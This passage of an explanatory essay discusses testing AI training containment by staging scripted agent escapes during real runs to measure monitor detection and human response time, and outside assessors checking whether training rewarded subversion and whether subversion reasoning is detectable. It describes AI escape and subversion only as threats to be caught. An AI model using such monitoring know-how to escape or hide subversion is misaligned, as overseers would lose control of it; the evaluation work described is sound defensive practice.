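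It could test the limits instead of the model. Without warning the people who respond to alerts, staff would stage escapes at random times during real training runs, using scripted agents and harmless targets. For each escape, they would record whether the monitor noticed, how long the run took to stop, and what the agent could have reached by then. If 300 independent staged escapes all stopped in time, the failure rate for escapes of that kind would probably be below 1%. This would test both the software and the human decision, which caused the September delay. New kinds of escape would still need the sort of attack testing OpenAI does with its own models.

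Someone other than the developer should choose the staged escapes and publish the results. OpenAI took a step in this direction in November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors. METR will study alignment and monitoring on the company's largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will test claims including that training did not reward subversion and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Apollo's terms, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to ask for confidential evidence to be removed from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

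The assessors may not see enough to answer the question. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that their access is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages. The company says it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. To assess the limits on training, the assessors would need at least the complete alert log, including alerts that staff dismissed, such as the one on 27 June.
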